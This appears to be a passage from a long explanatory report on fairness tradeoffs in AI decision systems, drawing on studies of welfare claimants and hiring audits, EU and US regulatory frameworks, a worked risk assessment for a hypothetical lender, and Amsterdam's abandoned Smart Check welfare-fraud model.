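These surveys sampled the general public, most of whom will never need a public defender. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) compared people who receive benefits with people who don't. Their three studies had 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain. The tradeoff was between speed and accuracy, rather than accuracy and fairness. An AI system would decide claims some weeks sooner than officials but wrongly reject more of them.

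In a representative American sample, people would on average accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants were less willing to use the AI system at every combination of speed and error, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. This difference is modest, and the overall average mostly hides it. Claimants made up 21% of the people who answered for themselves, so the overall average was only about 1 point below the non-claimants' average but nearly 5 points above the claimants'. In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), an article about the research, Dong warns policymakers against assuming that "the average opinion represents the reality of all stakeholders".

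Officials may not be able to correct for this by imagining themselves in a claimant's place. In the British study, the researchers paid participants to predict the other group's answers. Claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly, but non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI system by 4.2 points. Non-claimants who knew claimants, or had once received other benefits themselves, were not clearly better at predicting. In a third study, people chose between two AI systems, and claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about something else that non-claimants do not recognise.

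In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave people more freedom to define fairness. In sessions of nearly two hours, 26 people with no expertise in AI examined a model that rated applicants in the German credit data. They chose which groups to protect, how to measure fairness for each group and how much unfairness to tolerate.

Most participants wanted to protect people from differences in treatment by sex, age or foreign-worker status. Many added characteristics that the law does not protect, such as whether an applicant has a telephone (15 people) or dependants (12). Nobody chose equal selection rates. The most popular measure was counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person get the same decision if, for example, their sex were different and everything else on file stayed the same. Participants mostly set tolerances below 6%, stricter than the 10% or 20% that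 developers often allow. Ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities during the session.

The results show that people without training can make such choices and give reasons for them, but they don't show that a lender could do what those people asked for. The tasks did not require participants to give up any profit or accuracy. Some participants wanted both counterfactual fairness and equal true positive rates, which conflict in the lending example. If the lender's model ignores group membership, the present policy is counterfactually fair, but its true positive rates for the two groups differ by 30 points. Extending in B reduces that difference to about 5 points, but 600 of the 2,000 applicants would then get a different decision if they belonged to the other group.

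Luo and colleagues also decided in advance what would count as an answer. They recruited 30 people but left four out of the analysis because those four cared about whether the model judged an applicant's ability to repay, not about how its results differed between groups. The researchers had a clear reason to do this because they were studying fairness in outcomes. A bank that did the same would be excluding the applicants who thought it was asking the wrong question.

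### From preferences to a justification

Suppose the lender ran an excellent survey and 60% of people favoured its present policy. A refused applicant in group B might still object that most people are not in group B. A majority can vote to save itself money at the expense of a small group. Counting only affected people's views does not remove the problem, because applicants in group A are affected too and may outnumber those in group B.

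The deployer can also influence the result by choosing the question. Suppose that extending lending in group B would reduce a lender's profit by 12% and give loans to 180 more creditworthy people in that group. A lender that wanted to keep its present policy could mention only the lost profit, while one that wanted to change could mention only the additional loans.

Consultation can also leave the decision unchanged. In "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" (1969), Sherry Arnstein ranked ways of involving the public by how much power they give people. She placed consultation well below partnership, because officials can listen to people and then do what they had already planned. A deployer may even benefit from this kind of consultation, since it can then claim public support.

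Affected people's answers are still useful evidence of how a decision affects them. For example, borrowers who have defaulted can describe how much it hurt them, which the lender cannot learn from its accounts. But their answers do not settle how much profit the lender should give up to prevent that harm.

### Ways of giving affected people power

Surveys reach many people cheaply, and researchers can recruit more of those at risk. Dong and colleagues did this in Britain, where about half their participants were claimants. But respondents have no power over what happens next, and they usually answer within minutes.

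A panel gives people time to learn and change their minds, as ten of Luo and colleagues' participants did. Somebody must then combine their answers, and Luo and colleagues consider two ways to do it. Adopting the most popular choices could build a society's prejudices into the system. Having members negotiate is hard with large numbers and may end in deadlock. A small panel may also leave out the people who would suffer most, particularly if they can't spare two hours to take part.

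Representatives with votes can change the rule before it harms anyone. In Germany, works councils elected by current employees can refuse consent to an employer's guidelines for selecting staff, including guidelines drawn up with AI. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This goes further than consultation, but rejected applicants still have no vote. Loan applicants are harder to represent because they are scattered and seldom know one another. Consumer or civil rights groups could speak for them, although these groups might misjudge what applicants want, as non-claimants misjudged claimants.

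A veto would protect a minority from being outvoted, but it favours whoever does well under the present arrangement. If the lender can make only 700 loans and each group has a veto, group A could block any plan to move loans to group B. Stopping a system can also leave people with something worse. In 2020 Californians kept cash bail by voting down a plan to replace it with algorithmic risk assessments, after a campaign costing about $10 million portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. Bansak and Paulson recount that the result surprised much of the state's political elite, because cash bail had long been unpopular there.

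An appeal gives power to the individual, but only after the decision. It works best against factual errors. An applicant in group B whose record wrongly shows a default can ask the lender to correct it. If the record is right and her score is 0.6, an official who checks the file will refuse her again, because her complaint is about the cutoff. Telling British participants in Dong and colleagues' study that rejected claimants could appeal to a human official made no significant difference to their preferences, which suggests that they placed little value on appeals.

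Appeals can still expose a fault in the system if the deployer studies them together. If the lender's records counted late payers as defaulters, a series of successful appeals from group B could reveal the mistake. The lender would miss it if staff corrected each file without comparing them, or if few of the people it had wronged knew they could appeal.

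## How can the tradeoff be made in a risk assessment for one use?

A lender can learn from surveys and appeals, but someone still has to use that information to make a decision about one kind of loan. A use-case risk assessment is a written examination of one system in one use. It describes what the system is for, whom it could harm, how likely and serious each harm is, and what the deployer will do about it. It should end with a decision to use the system, change it or not use it.

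The same model can be acceptable in one use and not in another. Suppose a landlord buys the lender's scores to choose tenants. The scores predict loan repayment just as well as before, but nobody has checked whether they predict unpaid rent, and a person the landlord refuses may go without a home. The EU's AI Act allows for this by including the specific context and conditions of use in its definition of a system's "intended purpose".

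The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This definition leaves out benefits. For example, a loan applicant with a score of 0.6 has a 40% chance of defaulting, and a lender that wanted only to minimise defaults would refuse everyone. An assessment can show a tradeoff only if it also counts what people lose when the system turns them down.

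### What the official frameworks require

The best-known American framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. An organisation that follows it evaluates its system for bias, records the results, considers non-AI alternatives, and decides whether to go ahead. NIST acknowledges that accuracy, privacy and fairness can conflict, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

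Two international standards also focus on documentation. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's benefits and harms for individuals, groups and society. Under IEEE 7003, which covers algorithmic bias, organisations keep a "bias profile", a running record of how they have dealt with bias over a system's life. Neither standard sets a maximum gap between groups.

Australia's guidance for government agencies is more specific about tradeoffs. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Fairness*, part of the guidance for the government's AI impact assessment tool, recommends that agencies record how they balanced competing priorities and why their definition of fairness suits the use. They should then choose measures that match that definition, set clear acceptance criteria, and plan how to intervene or switch the system off if it doesn't meet those criteria. Each agency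 sets its own criteria, so a lenient agency could accept a 30-point gap. Its definition of fairness must still comply with discrimination law and with the principle that people can challenge official decisions.

The EU AI Act limits how developers can make this tradeoff more directly. Developers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable. Under *Article 10*, they must also take appropriate measures against harmful biases they find in their data. But the Act does not give a number for acceptable risk. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard meant to help developers comply, requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

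Public bodies, and lenders that score people's credit, will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must list the people it is likely to affect, the harms those people face, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The Act does not require them to weigh these harms against profit or against benefits to other applicants.

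The European standard on bias, prEN 18283, is unfinished. The European Commission formally requested it, and a working draft circulated in March, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists an English draft dated November 2026. The draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so developers and deployers will partly decide which biases count. A companion standard on data quality depends on this draft, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

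NIST's framework and the two international standards therefore let the lender choose any lawful policy, as long as it keeps a record. The AI Act could stop the lender from using a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

### Eight steps for the lender

Suppose the lender makes small unsecured loans in the United States, A and B are racial groups, and a repaid loan helps a borrower by 1 unit while a default harms them by 1 unit. The lender also has the second model described earlier, which gives a score of 0.9 to 450 people in group A and 250 in group B, and a score of 0.6 to 400 people in group A and 200 in group B. The lender could reach a decision in eight steps.

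1. State the goal and the alternative to using AI. The goal is repaid loans at a profit. Lending to all 2,000 applicants would lose 400 units, so the realistic alternative is a loan officer or a simple points system. The lender should try these on the same past applications and compare their profit and their errors in each group.

2. List the affected people and what each error costs them. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs the applicant and the lender a gain of 1 unit each, and a default costs the borrower 1 and the lender 2. The borrower's loss is a guess until the lender talks to people who have defaulted, and the record should describe it as a guess.

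3. Set the limits that the lender may not cross. Discrimination law requires one cutoff for both groups, which rules out extending loans only in group B. The lender also refuses to make one group worse off when nobody benefits, which rules out cutting group A's loans to match group B's. A European lender might have to rule out loans at 0.6 altogether, because EU law allows consumer credit only for people who are likely to keep up their payments.

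4. Choose measures that reflect those costs. Here those are each group's average benefit and its true positive rate. The lender should choose the measures before it sees any results. Otherwise it could defend its present policy by choosing precision, which is 90% in both groups.

5. Estimate the frontier and its uncertainty. The lender has lent only to people with a score of 0.9, so it has no recent repayment records for people with 0.6. If 65% of them would repay, lending to all 600 under the second model would cost 30 units. If only 55% would, it would cost 210.

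6. Look for options that improve both sides. The second model earns the same profit as the first and narrows the gap. The lender could also buy records of rent payments, or offer smaller instalments that reduce defaults, which would help both borrowers and the lender.

7. Choose, and write down the reasons.

8. Decide what to monitor and what would make the lender stop. It can count approvals in each group every month, but it may have to wait a year or more for repayments. It could suspend the model if fewer than 80% of borrowers with a score of 0.9 repay in either group, a result that chance would almost never produce if the scores were still accurate.

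The lender could deal with the uncertainty in the fifth step by running a trial. It would offer loans to a quarter of the applicants at 0.6, chosen by lot with the same chance in both groups, and tell them the odds of default. That would mean 100 loans in group A and 50 in group B. The lender now has these options.

| Option | Expected profit | Approval rates (A, B) | True positive rates (A, B) | Average benefit (A, B) |
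|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, approve at 0.9 (present policy) | 490 | 50%, 20% | 65%, 35% | 0.40, 0.16 |
| Second model, approve at 0.9 | 490 | 45%, 25% | 59%, 44% | 0.36, 0.20 |
| Second model, approve at 0.9, with the trial | 460 | 55%, 30% | 67%, 50% | 0.38, 0.21 |
| First model, approve at 0.6 or more | 370 | 80%, 50% | 91%, 71% | 0.46, 0.22 |
| Second model, approve at 0.6 or more | 370 | 85%, 45% | 93%, 68% | 0.44, 0.24 |

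The second model has the smaller approval gap at a cutoff of 0.9 (20 points against 30), but the first has the smaller gap at 0.6 (30 points against 40). If the lender lowers its cutoff because of the trial, it will have to compare the models again.

### Testing the reasons

In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) compare five ways of settling a conflict between values. The simplest is to let the most important value override the others, which they liken to ethical lip service. Another is to score each option on several characteristics, put the scores on a common scale, weight them, and add them up.

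Weighted scores can give strange results, even though they look objective. For example, we can score the four lending policies compared earlier by rescaling profit and the approval gap so that the worst policy on each gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averaging the two. Extending loans in group B scores highest, at 0.86. The present policy and cutting group A's loans tie at 0.5, although cutting them hurts group A and the lender and helps nobody. The score doesn't count the harm to people who lose their loans.

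Sanderson and colleagues also describe an approach from medical ethics, in which anyone who overrides one value for the sake of another must meet six conditions:

- They can give a stronger justification for the value they favour.
- Overriding the other value has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
- No morally better alternative exists.
- They override the other value as little as possible.
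- They keep the bad effects to a minimum.
- They treat the people affected impartially.

These conditions reveal mistakes that the weighted score doesn't show. Cutting group A's loans fails the third condition, because other policies close the gap with less harm. The trial does fairly well on the fourth and sixth, since it risks 150 loans instead of 600 and gives everyone at 0.6 the same chance. But the first condition depends on a moral view. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who wants the greatest total benefit and one who gives priority to the worst-off may make different choices that meet the same conditions.

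### The decision record

Suppose the lender chooses the second model with the trial. The middle column below summarizes the record of this decision. The last column shows what would change if the borrower lost 2 units from a default, for example because the loan was secured on the car they drive to work.

| Entry | A default costs the borrower 1 unit | A default costs the borrower 2 units |
|---|---|---|
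| Options considered | The five in the table above, after ruling out a separate cutoff for group B and cuts in group A | The same |
| Choice | Second model, approve at 0.9, with 150 trial loans at 0.6 | Second model, approve at 0.9, no trial |
| Who gains | Group B, by 50 units | Group B, by 35 units |
| Who loses | Group A, by 20 units, and the lender, by 30 | Group A, by 35 units |
| Reason | Group B is worse off under every option, and the trial replaces a guess about repayment with data | Group B is worse off under every option, and the change costs the lender nothing |
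| Remaining harm | The lender still refuses 480 people who would repay, and about 130 borrowers default | The lender still refuses 570 people who would repay, and about 70 borrowers default |
| What would reopen the decision | Fewer than 75 of the 150 trial loans repaid, or 100 or more; or evidence that a default costs borrowers more than 1.5 units | Evidence that a default costs borrowers less than 1.5 units, or new information that separates good risks from bad ones at 0.6 |

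In the middle column, the gains and losses cancel out exactly, so the lender can't defend this choice by saying it creates more total benefit. It has to argue that a unit matters more to group B, or that what it learns from the trial is worth the losses. A record that listed only the narrower gap wouldn't show this.

The trial disappears from the last column because of the borrower's break-even point. A loan helps the borrower on average only if their chance of repaying is above one half when a default harms them by 1 unit, or above two thirds when it harms them by 2. The lender's break-even point is also two thirds. With the smaller harm, people whose chance of repaying is between one half and two thirds would gain from loans that lose the lender money, so their interests conflict with its goal. The larger harm removes this conflict, because a loan to someone with a 0.6 chance of repaying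 is then bad for both sides.

The trial would leave some uncertainty. If the true repayment rate is 60%, the rate among 150 loans will usually fall between 52% and 68%, and the rate among the 50 loans in group B will usually fall between 46% and 74%. The chance of fewer than 75 repayments would be less than 1%, so that result is a good reason to stop. The chance of 100 or more would be about 6%, so the lender should repeat the trial after such a result before it lowers the cutoff for everyone.

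### What developers know and what deployers can measure

Many lenders and employers buy their models, so two organisations each hold part of the knowledge needed for this record. The developer knows what the model predicts, whose records it was trained on, how it performed for each group in tests, and which other models the developer tried and rejected. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

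Even an honest vendor can't know what approval rates its model will produce at a particular lender. Suppose a vendor tested the first model with a cutoff of 0.6 and reported that group B's approval rate was 63% of group A's. A lender that uses a cutoff of 0.9 would get 40% from the same model. If the vendor disclosed how many people in each group received each score, the lender could work out the result for any cutoff. The lender would still have to check the figures on its own applicants, who may differ from the people in the vendor's tests.

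Only the deployer can measure some of the other entries. It sees who applies, how often staff overrule the score, which appeals succeed and what happens to borrowers afterwards. It also decides what a refusal leads to, such as a rejection letter or an offer of a smaller loan. The developer needs some of these results because a fault that looks like chance at one bank may also appear at many others.

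European law limits how a bank and its vendor can share data. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, which the July amendment added, allows organisations to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The organisation may not give other parties access to the data, so a bank would probably have to test the model itself and send the vendor only totals. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deleting the data makes it harder to check for the same bias a year later.

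Deployers have the stronger reason to insist on disclosure. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Sarah Bana, an economist who studies hiring algorithms, as saying that the legal exposure "sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". The rulings against Workday suggest that vendors may be liable too, but employers can't rely on that for protection.

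### Audits that average the problem away

Bana helped lead the largest independent study of hiring algorithms in use, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The study used the vendor pymetrics' records from 2018 to 2022, which covered about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how other people in its database played. Applicants who scored below 0.5 got no recommendation and had little chance of an interview.

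Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold. An earlier study by pymetrics researchers had found no problem in similar pooled figures.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's rate failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 showed adverse impact against them. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The models had adverse impact on Black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions, but only 2 of 64 in sales. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants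 for the affected positions at the highest rate of any group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

Averages can hide this. Suppose a vendor's models recommend 75% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40% of Black applicants and 65% of white applicants for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, the pooled rate is 57.5% for both groups, even though a Black applicant for a finance job is much less likely to be recommended than a white one.

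The study is strong evidence against pooled audits. It also casts doubt on tests that developers run only before release, since the disparities appeared even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers inspected seven of the models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them in training. The people who later applied for a job may have differed from those in the test data. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how much employers would have had to give up to remove the disparities, because they had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job and could not see whether pymetrics had a fairer model available. Their findings may not extend to tools that read CVs.

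New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software. The example in the city's guidance appears to combine data from many employers and positions, the method that missed the problem at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately instead. Regulators have assessed disparities job by job for decades, and this would extend that practice to suppliers of hiring software.

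### Small groups and missing labels

Testing each position separately leaves fewer people in each test. Suppose a model recommends 58% of a large group, and only 30 people from another group apply. The difference would be statistically significant only if the second group's rate were about 40% or lower. If the true rate were 45%, which fails the four-fifths test, the significance test would usually miss the difference. Because a finding of "no significant difference" can mean either that the groups fare alike or that the group was too small to reveal a difference, an assessor should record the result for a small group as a range.

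A deployer can combine data from several years or several similar jobs, though combining jobs that are too different brings back the problem with averages. It can also interview applicants and review individual refusals, which may reveal a cause that 30 cases are too few to establish statistically. If a mistake would be severe, the deployer may be right not to use the system for a group until there is enough evidence that it works for them, provided that the alternative treats them better.

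Deployers often don't know who belongs to which group. About 60% of pymetrics applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing labels, and they expect they undercounted the total adverse impact. The share of positions affected could be higher or lower than they found, because the people who gave their race may differ from those who did not.

American rules have long prevented most lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants their race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Wrong estimates can make a disparity look smaller than it is. If the lender's estimates assigned a random 20% of each group to the other, the measured approval rates would be 44% and 26%, a gap of 18 points instead of 30. In practice the mistakes are not random, because people whose names and addresses are typical of their group may have different incomes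 from the rest of the group. The estimated gap can therefore be too small or too large.

The EU AI Act now permits more organisations to collect such data, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes for companies. But Article 4a expressly creates no duty to look for bias for deployers or for developers of systems that are not high-risk, so a bank in either group that prefers not to know about bias can still avoid collecting the evidence.

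### Assessments written after the decision

An organisation can also fill in all its assessment forms without learning anything from them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation that wanted its staff to adopt responsible AI practices. Its governance team had prepared templates, workflows and training, but the data scientists mostly ignored them. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made her. One team filled in the templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

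The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers could not record the meetings, so we cannot infer from it how common the behaviour is. But they found that the people who knew most about the models did not think the questions applied to them, and a better template won't solve that problem.

Nahar and colleagues then tried to change that with invented stories about unexpected harm from the kind of system each person was building. In one, software that schedules lift repairs puts off maintenance of a building's accessible lift because few people use it, which leaves a disabled employee trapped for hours. In a study of 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary examples, and they found five times as many new categories of harm. A team has to think of a harm before it can weigh it, though these findings don't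 show whether the practitioners went on to build safer systems.

An assessment written after the decision can still uncover harm, but it is poor evidence of why the organisation made its choice, because by then the people writing it know which measure makes the result look best. If the lender dates each entry and records its measures, limits and stopping conditions before it calculates anything, a reviewer can see whether it changed them later. The record should also give figures for the options the lender rejected, since a record with only one serious option is probably a justification for a decision already made.

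Some researchers want to replace the single assessment with continuous management. A 2026 article in *MIS Quarterly* proposes a system called FAIR (Fairness Adaptation through AI-augmented Responsiveness). Jing Tian, a co-author, explains it in an interview, Livingston's *Q&A* (2026), and compares fairness to cybersecurity, which no company can ensure with one inspection. FAIR divides a system into its data, its model and the rules that turn predictions into decisions. AI agents monitor each part for new disparities and test possible fixes, while people decide which disparities matter and approve the changes. A central team sets minimum standards for the whole firm, and human oversight increases with the stakes.

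Constant checking would suit the lender in some ways, because its trial produces results months after the decision, its applicants will change, and a fault could lie in any of the three layers. But it also produces false alarms. If the lender compares 20 pairs of groups each month and treats any result with at most a 5% probability of arising by chance as a warning, it should expect about one false warning a month even if nothing is wrong. When Bommasani and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, the number of positions that appeared to have adverse impact on Black applicants fell from 136 to 82.

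Frequent small fixes could also bring back the problem the record was meant to solve. Suppose an agent proposes moving ten loans from group A to group B each month, and a busy manager approves each change. After a year, the lender has moved 120 loans without anyone having decided on that total. The lender should record who loses from each fix, and reopen the whole decision once the changes add up to more than it agreed to at the start.

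## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model?

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam worked on Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city did most of what the assessment frameworks recommend. It wrote down its aims, chose a measure of fairness and gave reasons for it, compared the model with its own staff, consulted people on benefits, and ran a pilot that it was prepared to stop. It abandoned the model after the pilot.

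Outsiders can seldom study such a failure in detail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are still few independent evaluations of public systems in use. But Amsterdam gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, and ran the group's tests on applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods and results.

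### What the city wanted

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the story MIT Technology Review published with Lighthouse. Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy, said it may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

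Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

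These aims conflict less than the lender's profit and its applicants' access to credit do. A needless investigation upsets the applicant and wastes the city's money, so better predictions would help both. The remaining conflict is over the mistakes the model would still make and which groups they would affect.

The model used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide the application.

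The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". This label is broader than fraud, and the city admitted it was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

### Sharing out the mistakes

The city measured fairness by the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged. If 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people applied, the model should wrongly flag the same number of each. Officials chose this measure to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. They decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because they thought that measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

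The false positive rate is different because it leaves out everyone who needed investigating. The first model's figures show how much the measures can differ.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
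| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

Dividing the second row by the third shows that 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones did not need investigating. If the city had made the groups equal on its own measure by lowering the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who had filled in the form correctly would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant who had done the same. The non-Dutch applicant could reasonably object to that.

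The city's measure is easier to calculate, though, because officials need to investigate only the people the model flags. The false positive rate also depends on how many of the unflagged people had nothing wrong. The choice of measure also matters less among ordinary applicants, because few of them need investigating. If 7% of one group and 5% of another needed investigating, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of each group, the false positive rates would be 10.8% and 10.5%.

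### Reweighting the data

In 2022 the city tried the first model on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although the city had left nationality out of the data, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

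The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had been worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases where investigators had found no problem, they did the reverse.

Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and investigators found problems with 60 of the non-Western applicants and 40 of the Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 as 1.25, both groups have 50 problem cases. Among applicants without problems, each non-Western applicant counts as 1.25 and each Western one as 0.83, so both groups have 50 of those cases too. Training on the weighted data might make the model less likely to treat facts that mainly reveal nationality as signs of a faulty application.

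In the city's tests, the method removed most of the difference between nationalities. The reweighted model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had not tried to correct other biases. The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap. The city later said its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Facts that help reveal nationality, such as housing, may also be related to family life, so changing their influence could have changed the scores of parents of every nationality.

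Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that the city would have trouble detecting this.

### Does reducing one disparity always increase another?

Reweighting also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls this mathematically guaranteed. By its account, if the groups' base rates differ, narrowing the gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in the share of flags that are wrong, the share of people flagged, or both.

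The impossibility theorems don't prove this, because they only rule out closing all the gaps at once, and several can still shrink together. The first model's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a random 35% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. The table compares the gaps between the two groups, in percentage points, and adds an imaginary model that flags 90% of the people who need investigating and 10% of those who don't, in both groups.

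| Gap between the groups | First model | 35% of non-Dutch flags cancelled | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Among people not flagged, share who needed investigating | 12 | 16 | 5 |

Cancelling flags greatly narrows the gap in false positive rates without widening either of the gaps that were supposed to grow. It would still be a poor policy, because for every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants it would spare 62 people a needless investigation but miss 124 who needed one. It would also treat people differently because of their nationality, and it widens a gap that Lighthouse did not discuss, the one among people the model does not flag. The more accurate model narrows all five gaps, as one would expect from Elzayn and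 Goldin's accounting identity, in which better predictions reduce total unfairness.

Lighthouse was therefore right about what happened to this model but wrong that it had to happen. The same is true of the harm to parents. The city never tried to protect parents and migrants at the same time, so nobody knows whether it could have protected both groups or how much accuracy the model would have lost.

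### The pilot

The city then piloted the reweighted model on live applications. Lighthouse says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, but according to the city's own accounts it started in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags could now lead to real investigations.

The model's biases reversed. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers had chosen the cases. Even perfect equality between the groups would have been a doubtful gain if the model sent more people from every group to investigators.

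The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to settle because, as Lighthouse points out, the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

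The bias results may fairly be called "inconclusive", because the finding that the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men means little without the number of people it is based on. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men, chance would produce the same relative gap less than one time in fifty.

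In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

### What went wrong

More time would have helped with some of the model's faults but not others, and the threshold, set at 0.56, was probably the easiest to fix. The model was trained on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, so its scores overstated the chance among live applicants, where few were. Suppose the shares were 50% in training and 7% among live applicants, and that the people who needed investigating otherwise looked the same in both. The odds at a score of 0.56 are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying by 0.07/0.93 to adjust for the lower base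 rate gives odds of 0.096, a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of needing investigation, the city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94. Lighthouse also concludes that the threshold was too low. Raising it would have reduced needless investigations, but the model would have missed more of the applications that needed one.

A higher threshold might not have removed the new bias against Dutch applicants. The fall in the base rate should have shifted wrongful flags toward non-Dutch applicants instead. In the first model's data, a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong, so equality on the city's measure would leave them with a false positive rate about 31% higher than that of Dutch applicants. If those rates had carried over to live applications, where almost everyone has nothing wrong, the model would have wrongly flagged a larger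 share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants. Since the opposite happened, either the reversal was due to chance or something else changed between the test and the pilot, such as the kinds of people applying or the way investigators judged them. A longer pilot could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

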